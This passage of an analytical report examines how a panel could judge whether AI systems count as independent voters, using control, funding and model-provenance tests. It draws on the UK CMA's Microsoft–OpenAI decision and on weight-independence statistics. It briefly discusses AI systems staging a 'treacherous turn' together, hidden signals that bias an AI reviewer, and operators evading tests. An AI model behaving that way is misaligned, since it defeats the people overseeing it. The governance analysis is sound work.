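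This matters for the authors' reply to the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. They argue that many A-corps would profit from a stable legal order and would act together against any A-corp that attacked it. Ten A-corps might provide that protection if they ran ten unrelated models, but if the other nine ran the same model as the attacker, the conditions that made it turn could make them turn at the same time. Answering a different objection, the authors suggest that voters could prevent a "monoculture of AI goals" by requiring variety in how developers train models, which company boundaries would evidently not produce on their own.

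### Different goals under one certificate

Systems with different goals may also find it profitable to stay together. Suppose two of them could each earn $40,000 alone, or $100,000 between them by sharing data and computing power. An equal split gives each $50,000 to spend on its own purposes. The paper warns that two such systems would race to empty their shared account, but this happens only if each can spend without the other's approval. Requiring both to approve every payment would remove the danger, and so would giving each a spending limit. The company could then prosper for years even if its members never came to share a goal.

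The paper allows for a limited form of this. An A-corp could pay a subordinate system by letting it use some of the company's resources for its own ends, and Copenhagen might give up its preferred destination for a part in Istanbul's plans. The paper predicts that such systems will have narrow permissions, whereas the managers will share a goal. The two-signature company shows that the managers' goals may differ too. The arrangement that survives competition may be a workable bargain, which can end when one side gets a better offer.

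Sharing one certificate between two AI systems hardly matters for liability, because a fine reduces what both can spend and so gives each a reason to restrain the other. In a vote, however, the shared certificate could produce a false merge, in which two independent systems are counted as one. If the systems act for a landlord and a tenant who jointly own the A-corp, one vote on a rent rule cannot represent both. The company might abstain, or follow whichever system contributes more money. An outsider who saw only a valid certificate would not know that the landlord and tenant disagreed.

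### Lawsuits and votes

A court can correct a wrong count of independent A-corps after the harm is done. If a victim sues one A-corp and it has no assets, the judge can examine the owner's other companies and order the owner to pay. The registry makes that inquiry much easier because it connects the act to a company and the company to a person. The count must be right before a vote, though, because if three A-corps with a hidden common owner approve a payment, the money may be gone by the time anyone finds the connection.

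Suppose four A-corps apply for seats on a panel. One person owns two of them, and two unrelated people own the others, which both run the same model. The registry lists four legal persons and three owners. If the seats exist to represent people's interests, three votes is sensible, and the shared model is no reason to take a vote from either of the unrelated owners. If the panel exists to judge whether a bridge is safe, even three may be too many, because the two companies that share a model may overlook the same crack.

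## The control test: Microsoft and OpenAI before the UK competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, had to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had for years been its only supplier of computing, but it could not appoint any directors. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A public register of owners would not have shown the extent of that influence. A scheme that gives AI systems votes would have to decide whether to count two companies as one voter when one has this kind of influence over the other.

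### Three levels of control

The test in UK merger law is whether two businesses have ceased to be distinct, which can happen at three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to influence a company's commercial policy, including its strategy, budget and senior appointments. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without holding most of the votes. A controlling interest generally means more than 50 per cent of the voting rights. Reaching any of these levels, or moving from a lower level to a higher one, can lead to a merger review.

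Votes are the easiest evidence to measure. Important decisions in a UK company, such as the sale of major assets, often need a special resolution, which passes only with 75 per cent of the votes cast. A shareholder with more than 25 per cent can therefore block one, and the CMA is likely to treat that as material influence, according to its guidance of December 2025. Smaller holdings can be enough if some other shareholders don't vote. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) cites findings of material influence at 17.9 per cent, when the broadcaster BSkyB bought into its rival ITV, and at about 16 per cent, when Amazon invested in Deliveroo. A holder of 17.9 per cent can block a special resolution whenever turnout, including its own votes, is below 71.6 per cent, because it then casts more than a quarter of the votes.

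The CMA also looks at how many directors a shareholder can appoint and what the board decides. A right to appoint directors counts even if the shareholder has never used it, although the right to appoint just one is unlikely to be enough without other evidence.

Agreements matter when they make one company dependent on another and that dependence gives the second some power over the first's strategic decisions. For example, a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy, or a supplier could threaten to withhold an input that is hard to buy elsewhere. The CMA does not have to show that anyone has used this power. It may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies, without being told to, because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor.

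De facto control does not require a fixed percentage of shares. It is likely if a shareholder controls more than half of the votes cast at meetings, and it may exist if a company follows an expert investor's advice more closely than the investor's stake would justify. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between de facto control and material influence.

### What the CMA found

The investigation began in December 2023, after the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. It then hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and most of the staff signed a petition threatening to accept unless the board reinstated him. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. However, OpenAI's own staff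 and executives organised the petition, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the board and no decisive say over its new members. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them.

Microsoft's funding gave it more influence over OpenAI than its formal rights suggested. Its voting rights mostly covered the usual investor protections, but internal documents showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks.

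Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through the supply of computing power. Its control of that supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training. But Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses pay to use its models. The CMA found that, even after these changes, Microsoft could use computing to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

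Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI kept the right to use it. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did later make a deal with Apple, but the CMA noted that Microsoft seemed content with it. The deal is therefore weak evidence of independence, because OpenAI would have signed it whether it was acting freely or with Microsoft's permission.

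The companies' own statements were unreliable evidence of Microsoft's influence. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, and OpenAI later gave examples of how Microsoft used its position in relation to five critical inputs. A register based on declarations would have recorded OpenAI's first answer. The CMA could demand internal documents, but the administrator of a voting panel could do so only if the law or the panel's rules allowed it. Outsiders cannot fully check the CMA's judgement because the published decision omits many examples that are commercially confidential.

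### Why there was no merger

The CMA decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it. OpenAI had found new investors, arranged other sources of computing power and made deals with third parties, and some of these moves did not suit Microsoft.

That ended the case because merger law deals with changes in control. Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review. Only a later rise to de facto control would have given the CMA jurisdiction. The decision therefore does not establish that the two companies were independent, and the CMA stated that it did not rule out competition concerns. A voting panel would need to know who has influence on the day of the vote, regardless of when they acquired it.

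TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to promote economic growth had affected the outcome, and that the decision came one day after the review's formal launch. The short interval is weak evidence of haste, because the CMA had invited comments fifteen months earlier, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. A more serious difficulty is that Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity during the review, six weeks before the decision, and the CMA gave particular weight to this change. An operator could also loosen its control over an AI system before a test and tighten it afterwards, so a panel would have to repeat the test.

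### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA also reviewed Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It closed both cases without finding a merger, but for different reasons.

| Partnership | Finding on influence | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025) | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | No new change of control |
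| Google and Anthropic (November 2024) | No material influence | The companies had not ceased to be distinct |
| Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024) | None reached | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too low |

In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA examined whether Google had influence over Anthropic and based its decision on finding that it did not. Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on the board. It had a right to be consulted on important business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic bought computing power from Amazon as well as Google and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents recorded a great deal of contact, most of it technical. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, but the CMA left open whether the companies'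 share of supply could have given it jurisdiction.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and was its main cloud provider. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that such arrangements could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether they had, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25 per cent. An investor could control the daily decisions of a start-up with no UK sales, and the arrangement could still fall outside the CMA's jurisdiction. A panel could therefore use the Google decision as evidence that Google and Anthropic were separate in late 2024, but it could not use the Amazon decision to show the same for Amazon.

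Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* reports that the CMA found Microsoft's agreements with Mistral, a French developer, too minor to create dependence. But Microsoft had hired the core team of Inflection, an American developer, and gained access to its intellectual property, which the CMA treated as the acquisition of a business. An ownership register would have missed this change because it would still have listed Inflection as a separate company.

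### Microsoft's position since the decision

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of the new for-profit corporation, while OpenAI's non-profit parent would keep the power to appoint the board. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

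Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI is above the UK's 25 per cent mark, which is based on the power to block special resolutions. But OpenAI is a Delaware company with its own voting arrangements, so the stake may not give Microsoft that power. In its December 2025 guidance, the CMA still cited its March decision as an example of strong influence without voting rights.

The UK test is also likely to remain open-ended. A bill announced in May 2026 would have clarified what "material influence" means, but Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reports that the government appears to have shelved it.

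### Fixed thresholds

Some laws avoid this kind of inquiry by setting an ownership threshold. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published its Affiliates Rule in September 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies in which certain restricted parties, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50 per cent. The US Treasury already had a similar rule for its own sanctions list, but according to the law firm Fenwick, BIS restrictions had not historically applied to a company just because a restricted party owned it.

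The rule is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Dechert notes that the extension leaves the rule's terms unchanged, and that the rule's requirements will return unless BIS acts again.

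BIS took a different approach in another November 2026 rule, on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose ultimate parent is in China or certain other places. Ten subsidiaries of one Chinese parent would all meet that description, however many companies stood in between.

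California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, puts its strictest duties on developers of the largest models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a sister company with $250 million therefore have a combined $550 million, which is over the threshold. This stops a group from avoiding the duties by splitting itself up, but the law sets no percentage for control, so there could still be disputes over whether a large minority stake counts.

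### A holding of 49 per cent

Suppose a company on the BIS list holds 49 per cent of the shares and votes in a foreign AI developer, and many small shareholders hold the rest. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the developer, because the threshold is 50 per cent. The company would not have a controlling interest under UK law either. But it could easily block a special resolution, so the CMA would probably find material influence.

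The CMA might also find de facto control. The small shareholders hold the other 51 per cent of the votes. If they cast only 60 per cent of theirs, the company's 49 per cent becomes about 62 per cent of the votes cast. The company would lose its majority only if the small shareholders cast more than 96 per cent of their votes.

The US Affiliates Rule can also apply where the UK test would find no controlling interest. For example, the rule refers to ownership, so a 60 per cent holding of non-voting shares would appear to meet it. Two listed companies holding 30 and 25 per cent of a developer would also bring it under the rule, even if they were rivals that always voted against each other.

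An administrator can apply a fixed threshold in minutes if the ownership records are accurate, but an owner who knows the threshold is 50 per cent can hold 49. The CMA's approach is harder to evade, but it took fifteen months in the OpenAI case. A panel could combine the two by automatically merging votes when a holding exceeds 50 per cent, and investigating any holding above 25 per cent, any right to appoint directors and any contract with a sole supplier.

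The panel should not merge votes whenever it finds material influence, because several parties can have material influence over the same company. If Google and Amazon both had it over Anthropic, such a rule would count all three as one voter, even though Google and Amazon are competitors. Only Anthropic's vote would be in doubt, so the panel could discount that vote and count the other two in full.

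### Who can direct an AI system

Company law identifies who can direct a company, but outsiders may still be able to direct an AI system that an independent company owns. The most important powers are to rewrite the system's instructions, change its weights, use its credentials and stop it from running.

Power over a system's instructions is the most direct form of control. Anyone who can edit the text that a system reads before each task can tell it how to vote, and can make the change only for the vote that matters. The operator normally has this power but may have given it to a contractor who maintains systems for many customers. If one contractor can edit the instructions of three panel members without anyone's approval, a control test should count them as one. The same applies if someone can write to the systems' memories or choose which documents their search tools return, and that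 is enough to decide their votes.

Changing the weights can alter a system more deeply, but it is a less precise way to win a vote. When a developer rents out its model, as in the example of the two insurers, a change may affect every customer. To target one panel member, the developer would have to supply a special version to that member's account. An operator without its own copy of the weights can ask for a version that stays the same, but may have to trust the developer to provide it.

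Credentials are the keys or passwords that a system uses to submit its vote. Whoever holds them can vote without running the system, so a panel could inspect the model and its instructions, find nothing wrong and still receive a vote that someone else cast. Identity networks for people face the same danger when one person holds many members' account keys.

A system's operator, its cloud host and any developer that rents out the model can each stop the system from running. For a business that used OpenAI's API in early 2025, these were the business itself, Microsoft as the API's exclusive host, and OpenAI as the developer.

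Anyone who can rewrite a system's instructions or use its credentials can choose how it votes, which resembles de facto control. The power only to stop it from running is closer to a veto, which the CMA gives as an example of influence short of control. A panel could ask each operator for a list of the accounts with these powers and a log of recent changes. It would also need to check the answers, because OpenAI's account of Microsoft's influence changed.

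### Does a cloud host control its customers' systems?

Suppose two rival companies each have an AI system on a panel of five, and both rent their machines from the same cloud host. The host can switch the systems off, though it cannot edit their instructions.

The argument for treating the host as the controller of both rivals is that a host that can stop a system may be able to direct it by threatening to do so. The CMA recognises in its guidance that a supplier may gain material influence if it could threaten to withdraw an important input that the customer cannot readily get elsewhere. Under some voting rules, the host could change the result even if the customers did not give in. Suppose both rivals and one other member oppose a motion, while the remaining two members support it. The motion fails by three votes to two. But if the rule is a majority of votes cast, the host can switch off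 the two rivals and the motion passes by two votes to one.

The argument against merging the two systems' votes is that the host cannot make either system vote yes by switching it off. Customers would notice the interruption, and the host could lose their business and face a claim for breach of contract. The rivals would also continue to disagree on every question in which the host had no interest, so merging their votes would usually be a false merge. The Google decision supports this argument. The CMA found no material influence even though Google supplied Anthropic with computing, partly because Anthropic had other suppliers.

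Much depends on whether the operator can move to another host in time. An operator with its own copy of the weights and an account at a second host can ignore the threat and restart its system there, though perhaps not before voting closes. If only one host offers the model, the operator cannot move. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft's computing, but the CMA still did not find that Microsoft controlled it.

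The panel should therefore not merge two systems' votes just because they share a host, but it should limit what the host can do. If motions need three of the five seats instead of a majority of votes cast, the host can no longer pass a motion by switching off the systems that oppose it. It could still block a motion by switching off two supporters, so the panel should also require a tested backup with another host. The case for merging the votes becomes much stronger if the host can also rewrite the systems' instructions or use their credentials, or if there is evidence that both operators have changed their votes under threat.

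## The funding test: rival developers with the same investors

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both. Google, which trains its own models, owns part of Anthropic. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had an AI system on a panel, anyone applying a funding test would have to decide whether three shared investors make the two companies count as one voter.

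### Who has paid whom

Announcements are a poor guide to ownership. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI. The companies never finalised that deal, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia put $30 billion into a later funding round instead. Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The conditions were a stock-market listing or a major technical breakthrough, reports 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times. Neither had happened by August 2026, but Amazon had already paid the full $50 billion.

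| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion paid, for about 5% | $18 billion paid by August 2026, out of up to $33 billion; 14.7% after the listing | Its own models |
| Microsoft | More than $13 billion invested; about 27% in October 2025 | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025; bought shares in November 2026 | Its own models |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025 and partly paid by February 2026; bought shares in November 2026 | xAI, Safe Superintelligence |
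| Google | No stake reported | Up to $40 billion promised in April 2026, $10 billion of it immediately; 13.7% after the listing | Its own models |

The November purchases were part of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of about $26 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, so this money counts as paid. It did not say how much each company bought. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts Google's purchase at $10 billion and treats it as part of the earlier promise. Nolan (2026) reports that $30 billion of that promise depended on milestones, which would leave up to $20 billion still to come.

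Money an investor has yet to pay may give it more influence than money it has already handed over. Amazon cannot easily take back the $18 billion it has put into Anthropic, but up to $15 billion more may depend on Anthropic meeting milestones. How much leverage this gives Amazon depends on who decides whether Anthropic has met them.

The same companies also sell computing to the developers they fund. Anthropic has committed to spending $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over a decade, according to DT Next's *Amazon Plans to Invest Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic*, and OpenAI has added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion agreement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic will also pay SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers. A funding test that covered computing would therefore connect Anthropic to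 xAI even if they had no investor in common.

### What the investors get

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes investor rights that go well beyond a share of the profits. At least one investor could advise its developer and received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud.

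Much of the money also went back to the investor. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by January 2025, and Anthropic had committed to spending at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Such commitments make it expensive for a developer to leave an investor it disagrees with.

For a panel, the most troubling finding may be how much investors can learn about developers from the inside. One investor saw its developer's weekly revenue figures, and at least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. An investor with this kind of access to two rivals could learn how both planned to vote and pass the information on, which would defeat a sealed ballot.

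FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and confidentiality often prevented them from saying which partnership contained a particular term. The companies' evidence also ended in September 2024, before Amazon invested in OpenAI or Nvidia in Anthropic, so a panel would have to ask for the newer contracts.

### How a simple rule merges the field

The simplest funding test merges any two developers that share an investor. Under this test, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence would count as one voter because Nvidia has invested in all four. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would join them if the rule also merged investors with the developers they fund. New developers might soon join them too. The Decoder's *Nvidia pumps over 40 billion dollars into AI partners* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company wants to support "all" developers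 of AI models.

Meta is not in the table, but it would probably fail the funding test too. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock have long been among the largest outside shareholders of Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly because their funds track the whole stock market. A panel of seven or eight American developers could therefore end up with only one vote.

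A minimum holding would avoid this, but the level matters. If the threshold were 5 per cent of both developers, Amazon would be the only company in the table that might still connect OpenAI and Anthropic. It owns "about" 5 per cent of OpenAI, so whether the two developers had one vote or two could depend on rounding. A lower threshold would be hard to enforce. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic's filing does not individually name investors with less than 5 per cent unless they were selling shares in the listing.

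If developers counted as linked only when the same investor held at least 10 per cent of both, OpenAI and Anthropic would be separate, and most index-fund holdings would fall below the threshold. But if the rule also covered developers' direct stakes in each other, Google and Amazon would still count as one because both hold stakes in Anthropic. A rule based on material influence could have the same result. The panel should therefore compare developers two at a time and discount only the votes of the pair in question.

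Amazon's stake in Anthropic also shows how a company can stay under a threshold without giving up its financial interest. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake from 14.7 to about 23.8 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but Amazon chose to keep a cap on its ownership. A threshold should therefore count shares that an investor has the right to acquire.

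### Measuring a shared interest

Economists who study common ownership (the same investors holding shares in competing companies) use a measure that avoids an all-or-nothing answer. O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) is the standard reference. They assume that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to each shareholder's control. If some of those shareholders also own part of a rival, the managers will care to some extent about the rival's profit. The weight that firm J puts on the profit of its rival K is

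weight = Σ (control share in J × profit share in K) ÷ Σ (control share in J × profit share in J)

where Σ means adding up over all of J's investors. A weight of 0 means that J ignores K's profit. A weight of 1 means that J values a dollar of K's profit as highly as a dollar of its own, as it would if the two had merged.

If an investor holds 20 per cent of J and 10 per cent of K, and control of each firm is proportional to shares, the numerator is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. If a founder with no stake in K holds the other 80 per cent of J, the denominator is (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.68, and the weight is about 0.03. If thousands of small shareholders hold that 80 per cent instead, their squared shares add almost nothing, so the denominator falls to about 0.04 and the weight rises to about 0.5.

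The investor's holdings are the same in both cases. In the first, the founder can outvote the investor and gains nothing when K does well. In the second, the investor is the only shareholder large enough for J's managers to worry about. A threshold based on the investor's stakes alone would treat the two cases alike.

A panel could give the pair two votes minus the weight, or 1.97 votes in the first case and 1.5 in the second. But the weight can depend on which firm is making the decision. If small shareholders also hold the other 90 per cent of K, the weight that K puts on J's profit is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. K's managers would value J's profit twice as highly as their own, because their one large shareholder owns twice as much of J. The panel would have to cap the weight at 1 and either choose one firm's weight or average the two.

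In Anthropic's case, the result depends heavily on the control shares. If votes followed share ownership, Amazon's stakes alone would lead Anthropic to put a weight of just under 0.2 on OpenAI's profit, assuming that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's only large shareholders. But Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Infobae reports that they gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. With its control share set at zero, Amazon adds nothing to the weight.

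Zero is probably too low an estimate of control. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing and may owe it billions more, and the UK authority found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI without a seat on its board. An administrator using the formula would still need judgement to estimate control from contracts as well as votes.

### Do common owners change what companies do?

The weight describes an incentive, and economists disagree about whether managers act on it. The best-known evidence is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), in which Azar, Schmalz and Tecu compared American air fares on the same routes as investors' holdings in the competing airlines changed. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners. They found a similar pattern when they used only the changes caused by BlackRock's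 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which had little to do with air fares.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reworked the original study's analysis, which used a measure that combines the airlines' ownership with their market shares. They found that the measure's link with fares came from the market shares, which can move with fares for many other reasons, such as a change in demand.

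Shared ownership may weaken competition even if, as critics also argue, a fund manager with shares in thousands of companies is unlikely to tell an airline what to charge. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz reported in 2023 that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance when its shareholders also own shares in its competitors. Managers with weaker incentives may compete less aggressively.

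Even if the airline findings are right, they might not apply to AI developers. An airline's shareholders gain when fares rise, but Nvidia also sells chips to the developers it owns shares in. It sells more chips when those developers race to build larger models, so it may prefer that they compete hard. A high weight is therefore a good reason to examine two developers' contracts, but only weak evidence that the developers will vote together.

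### Dependence on one payer

Some members of a panel may have no shareholders in common but depend on one customer for their income. This could apply to a small company that runs one AI system, or to an evaluator (an organisation that tests other developers' models). Auditors have the same problem because the companies they audit pay their fees.

Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed client provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five years the firm must normally resign. The UK standard is stricter and requires a firm to give up a listed client whose fees will regularly exceed 10 per cent of the firm's income.

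If the 15 per cent limit applied to a panel, an evaluator that earns $4 million of its $10 million income from one developer would exceed it. The panel could still accept the evaluator's work for a limited period if someone independent reviewed it, which would give the evaluator time to find other customers. Payments from a developer's affiliates and free computing should count towards the total, and the computing may be worth more than the cash. The accountants' code also bans audit fees that depend on the result, and likewise an evaluator should not earn a bonus when a model passes.

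A limit on fees as a share of a firm's total income would not have caught the most famous case, Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. But Enron was a major client of the Houston office that did the audit, and the people there had much more to lose than the firm as a whole. The UK standard partly deals with this by also applying its limit to the part of the firm used to calculate the lead auditor's share of profits. A panel should likewise measure the income of the team that runs the system or does the evaluation, since a large parent company can make a dependent team look independent.

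### When shared money means shared direction

Developers sometimes oppose their investors in public. Two months after Nvidia committed about $10 billion to Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jacobs, in *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*, notes that many people took this as criticism of Nvidia. The remark is better evidence of independence than disagreement on a subject the investor doesn't care about, because Nvidia had a direct commercial interest in those sales.

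Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken opposite sides on military work. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours of the government retaliating against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a partnership with the Pentagon. Amodei called OpenAI's account of its deal "mendacious". If the two companies' votes had been merged because they share investors, one side of this dispute would have gone unrepresented.

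The investors don't always agree with each other either. Microsoft considered legal action over Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, according to the Financial Times report that 张 cites. Microsoft's own contract with OpenAI gave it the power to delay Amazon, which agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated that contract.

Shared money is a stronger sign of shared direction when the investor cares about the result and can reward or punish both developers for it. For example, the investor might be due to pay an instalment soon after the vote, or might be able to cancel a supply contract. The best evidence would be a record of both developers changing their positions after hearing from the investor. A panel that found such a record should merge their votes on the subjects that record covers.

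In most other cases, the panel could ask members to abstain when a common investor has a stake in the result. If a panel of five includes systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all three would abstain from a vote on buying Nvidia chips. The quorum would then have to allow the other two members to decide, or the panel would need substitutes unconnected to Nvidia, which may be difficult to find. All five could vote on a safety standard that affects Nvidia no more than anyone else.

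## The provenance test: finding out whether two models share an origin

Two AI systems can have unrelated owners and investors and still run on the same model. A provenance test should reveal this, but the panel first has to decide what counts as the same model.

Of the senses of sameness in the forum post on "the same" AI, pretrain identity (descent from one pretraining run) is the most useful for counting origins. Parameter identity is too easy to evade, because an hour of fine-tuning would make a copy count as a different model.

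The post also lists shared context, where two actions draw on the same text. This matters more when one system checks another. Suppose a model writes code and then reviews it. If the review instruction comes after the code in the same text, the reviewer reuses the internal calculations the model made while reading the original request, and a hidden signal in those calculations could influence both the code and the review. Putting the review instruction first prevents this by making the model recalculate everything, although the writer and reviewer are still the same model. Shared context belongs with the control test because an operator can change what a system reads from one vote to the next. Shared rewards during training also give two systems a reason to cooperate, but usually only the developer's records would show them.

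### Comparing the weights

Pretraining starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from the finished weights of an existing model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) to test whether two models had separate random starts. Their test begins with the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. It then produces a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if that assumption is true. A very small p-value is evidence of a shared origin.

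The distance between two sets of weights means little on its own, because nobody knows in advance how far apart unrelated models should be. Zhu and colleagues get a baseline by shuffling a model's hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements in each layer. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's answers. The random starting weights favour no particular order of units, and the usual training methods apply the same rule to every unit, so the same training process was equally likely to produce the shuffled copy.

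In the simplest version of the test, the researchers make 99 copies of the first model, shuffle the order of the units in each, and measure how similar the original and each copy are to the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the original has a one in 100 chance of being the most similar. If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, it has inherited the order of the units, so the original should be more similar to it than every copy is. The p-value is then 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies.

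A faster version needs no copies. For each layer, a program pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then calculates a rank correlation, which is high if unit 1 is paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. With only five units, two unrelated models would produce that exact order once in 120 tries, and real layers have thousands. Fisher's method combines the p-values from all *L* layers into one number:

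*X* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_L)

If the models are independent, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for the whole model. For example, if each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, no layer would be convincing alone, but *X* would be about 147 and the combined p-value about two in 100 million.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an origin. The faster test gave every related pair a p-value near zero, often too small for the computer to represent. The unrelated pairs they report in detail had p-values too high to suggest a shared origin, such as 0.60 for Llama 2 and the original Llama. Meta made both of those models, so a control test might count them as one system even though this test treats them as separate.

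Neither a model's name nor its developer's name reliably shows its origin. Version 1.5 of the model Vicuna descends from Llama 2, but version 1.1 does not. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. If one member of a panel ran Miqu and another ran Llama 2, their models would appear independent because they came from different companies, even though one derives from the other.

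The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with different random starts. They ran four versions of the test on the pair at each of four points in training. Only one of the sixteen p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

### When the developer hides the link

A developer can disguise a fine-tuned model by shuffling its hidden units after training. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but removes the inherited order, so the test above fails. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many modern language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate sets of weights. The test uses this feature, because anyone who reorders one set must reorder the other in the same way, or the answers change.

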